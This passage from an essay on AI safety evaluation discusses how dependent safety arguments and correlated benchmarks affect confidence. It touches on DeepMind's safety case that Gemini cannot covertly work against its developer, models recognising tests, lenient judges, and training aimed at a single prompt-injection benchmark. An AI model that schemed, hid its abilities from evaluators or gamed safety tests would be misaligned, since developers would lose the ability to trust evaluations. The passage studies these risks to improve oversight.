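The third example seems paradoxical because each leg on its own raises confidence from a starting point of 80%. It happens because the proof is too easy to pass if the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright assume that any program passes against a wrong specification. Against a correct one, a program with any fault almost never passes, and the expert expects only about 1% of programs to be perfect. A successful proof therefore raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. In this example, a wrong specification nearly always comes with a faulty checker, so the test results lose much of their value as well.

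Similar reasoning applies to the stack of five safety tests, where a perfect record was evidence that a model recognises when it is being tested. A perfect score can also suggest that the judge is lenient.

Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of the beliefs in the third example look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether the effect occurs in practice. Their result still shows that more favorable evidence can lower confidence in a safety claim. This is possible because a second argument can reveal a problem with the first, whereas an independent backup pump cannot make a cooling system less reliable.

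### Dependence in safety-case guidance

Recent guidance on safety cases addresses dependence but leaves much of it to the assessor's judgement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calculates confidence for part of an argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That part has seven components, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each component needs about 99.3% confidence, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

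This calculation treats the components as independent. Barrett and colleagues suggest that it might be easier to become confident in a claim if several different arguments supported it, but that too depends on how much the arguments overlap. They knew of no standard guidelines on how developers of advanced AI should assess confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give rules for combining arguments that support the same claim. Assurance 2.0 is their general method for building and checking safety cases. If two arguments are independent, the combined doubt is the product of their separate doubts. For example, 95% confidence from testing and 90% from analysing the program's code leave a combined doubt of 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

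If nobody knows how the arguments overlap, only limits are available:

larger of the two confidences ≤ combined confidence ≤ sum of the two, up to 100%

If two arguments each give 49% confidence, the combined confidence could be anywhere from 49%, if they remove the same doubts, to 98%, if they remove entirely different ones. If the arguments were independent, it would be 74%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying these possibilities to see whether the decision would change.

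They also want the safety case to include an explicit argument for independence, with its own evidence. Suppose an assessor is only 90% confident that the testing and the code analysis are different enough. The combined confidence then falls from 99.5% to 99.5% × 0.9, or about 89.5%. This is less than the 95% from testing alone, because the calculation assigns zero confidence to the case in which the two overlap. The lower limit above would be a fairer figure for that case.

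Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If nobody knows whether the auditor and the system share a component, the audit gets no credit for independence on that point.

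Two sets of evaluations can also depend on one assumption that neither tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an example. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly working against its developer's intentions. It said a model would need both great skill at stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to do so, and that evaluations showed Gemini lacked at least one. Since lacking either would be enough to prevent the harm, the argument seems to offer two lines of defence.

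But both lines depend on the premise that severe harm requires stealth and awareness. The reviewers objected that a single bad change can cause great damage without concealment. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million within 45 minutes. If a model could cause severe harm this way, good results on both sets of evaluations would not show that it is safe.

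The reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence using likelihood ratios, which measure how much more likely a result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found that the exercise made them examine the evidence more carefully, but that its outputs were not directly useful. Figures like the 0.9 and 0.3 in a made-up example are hard to justify for a real evaluation.

### What 210 benchmarks measure and leave out

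If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests on a benchmark, that pass rate describes only that model's answers. It does not measure how likely a safe model is to pass the test, or how often unsafe models pass.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found a wide gap between what they measure and the claims people base on them. The table shows how many benchmarks had each feature.

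| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use a fixed set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Test only for known risks, defined in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Use single exchanges, with no longer conversation | 143 | 68% |
| Base definitions or measures on an established framework or standard | 79 | 38% |
| Document their blind spots | 72 | 34% |
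| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

Only two of the 210 looked for unforeseen risks. Yu and colleagues warn that this focus on known risks can create unwarranted confidence.

The gaps also make the tests dependent on one another. A model that gives harmful advice only after a long conversation could pass any of the 143 single-exchange benchmarks, so passing twenty of them would be hardly more reassuring than passing one. The results correlate strongly among the unsafe models with this flaw, but the correlation would not appear in a panel where no model has it.

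Even for known risks, a pass rate can be a poor guide to what happens in use. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. By their figures, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests, which made up about 0.05% of real conversations, and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which made up about 5.9%. That gives about 1 unrefused request in 90,000 conversations for self-harm and 1 in 110 for sexual content. The refusal rates are fairly close, but the estimated exposure differs by a factor of about 800. This estimate doesn't account for severity, and one answer about self-harm could do far more damage than many sexual ones.

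### The case for running correlated tests anyway

A test that correlates closely with an existing one can still be worth paying for, because evaluations are software and can have bugs. Suppose each evaluation has a 5% chance of a serious error, such as a script that counts unreadable answers as safe. If two teams build their tests separately and make unrelated mistakes, the chance that both tests have such an error is only 0.25%.

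A close correlation between two tests also makes errors easier to spot. If two prompt-injection tests have ranked earlier models almost identically, and a new model comes first on one and last on the other, someone should check the scoring. The same disagreement between two uncorrelated tests would not suggest an error, because such tests normally rank models differently.

Duplicate tests can also reveal training aimed at a single benchmark. One training method in Chen and colleagues' study greatly improved the score on one prompt-injection benchmark but hardly changed it on another. A developer who ran only the first benchmark would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

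A second test meant to catch mistakes in the first should measure the same property but share as little else as possible, including code, judge, answer format and staff. It still won't detect a danger that both tests leave out. A developer with money for only one more evaluation therefore has to decide whether to worry more about a mistake in the existing test or a gap in its coverage.

### What an evaluator can report

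Anyone who publishes a new safety evaluation can give readers most of what they need to judge how much evidence it adds. The entries in the right-hand column are invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Panel | 42 models from 11 developers, all released in 2026. We left out two because we could not read over a tenth of their answers. |
| Capabilities correlation | 0.35, with a 95% range of -0.05 to 0.65 from resampling whole developers. |
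| Overlap with existing tests | 0.80 with an established refusal benchmark, and 0.77 after adjusting for capability. |
| Scoring method | An LLM judge, with its version and instructions published. It agreed with human labels on 91% of 200 answers. Unclear answers count as half safe. |
| Remaining doubt | Single requests in English only. We have not tried the test on models with known flaws. |

This would show that the test largely repeats an existing refusal benchmark and that capability does not explain the overlap. The overlap might come from how strictly models refuse requests or from a shared judge, so the evaluator should also report results on harmless requests and state whether the two tests use the same judge.

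The entry on the panel should explain every exclusion. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend noting, for each important record in an audit, whether the observation was complete, which population it came from, and what the auditors left out and why. They cite a survey of web addresses in which 74 readings stopped at exactly the maximum size the software could handle. Those records could be genuine and tamper-proof and still describe only part of a page.

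Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact model version, access date, settings, instructions and judge, because small changes to any of them can alter the results. They also prefer terms such as "observed frequency" over "probability", because a failure rate on chosen prompts is not the chance of harm when the model is in use.

Remaining doubt is the hardest entry to fill in because it should cover the whole stack. An evaluator who cannot estimate how much the tests' errors overlap can calculate the result under different assumptions about the overlap, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest. For the two tests in the first example, the probability of safety after two passes is 90% if their errors are unrelated and 75% if they always make the same errors. If a developer would release the model at 90% but not at 75%, the decision depends on the overlap. Measuring the overlap on models with known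 flaws would then be more useful than adding a third test of the same kind.
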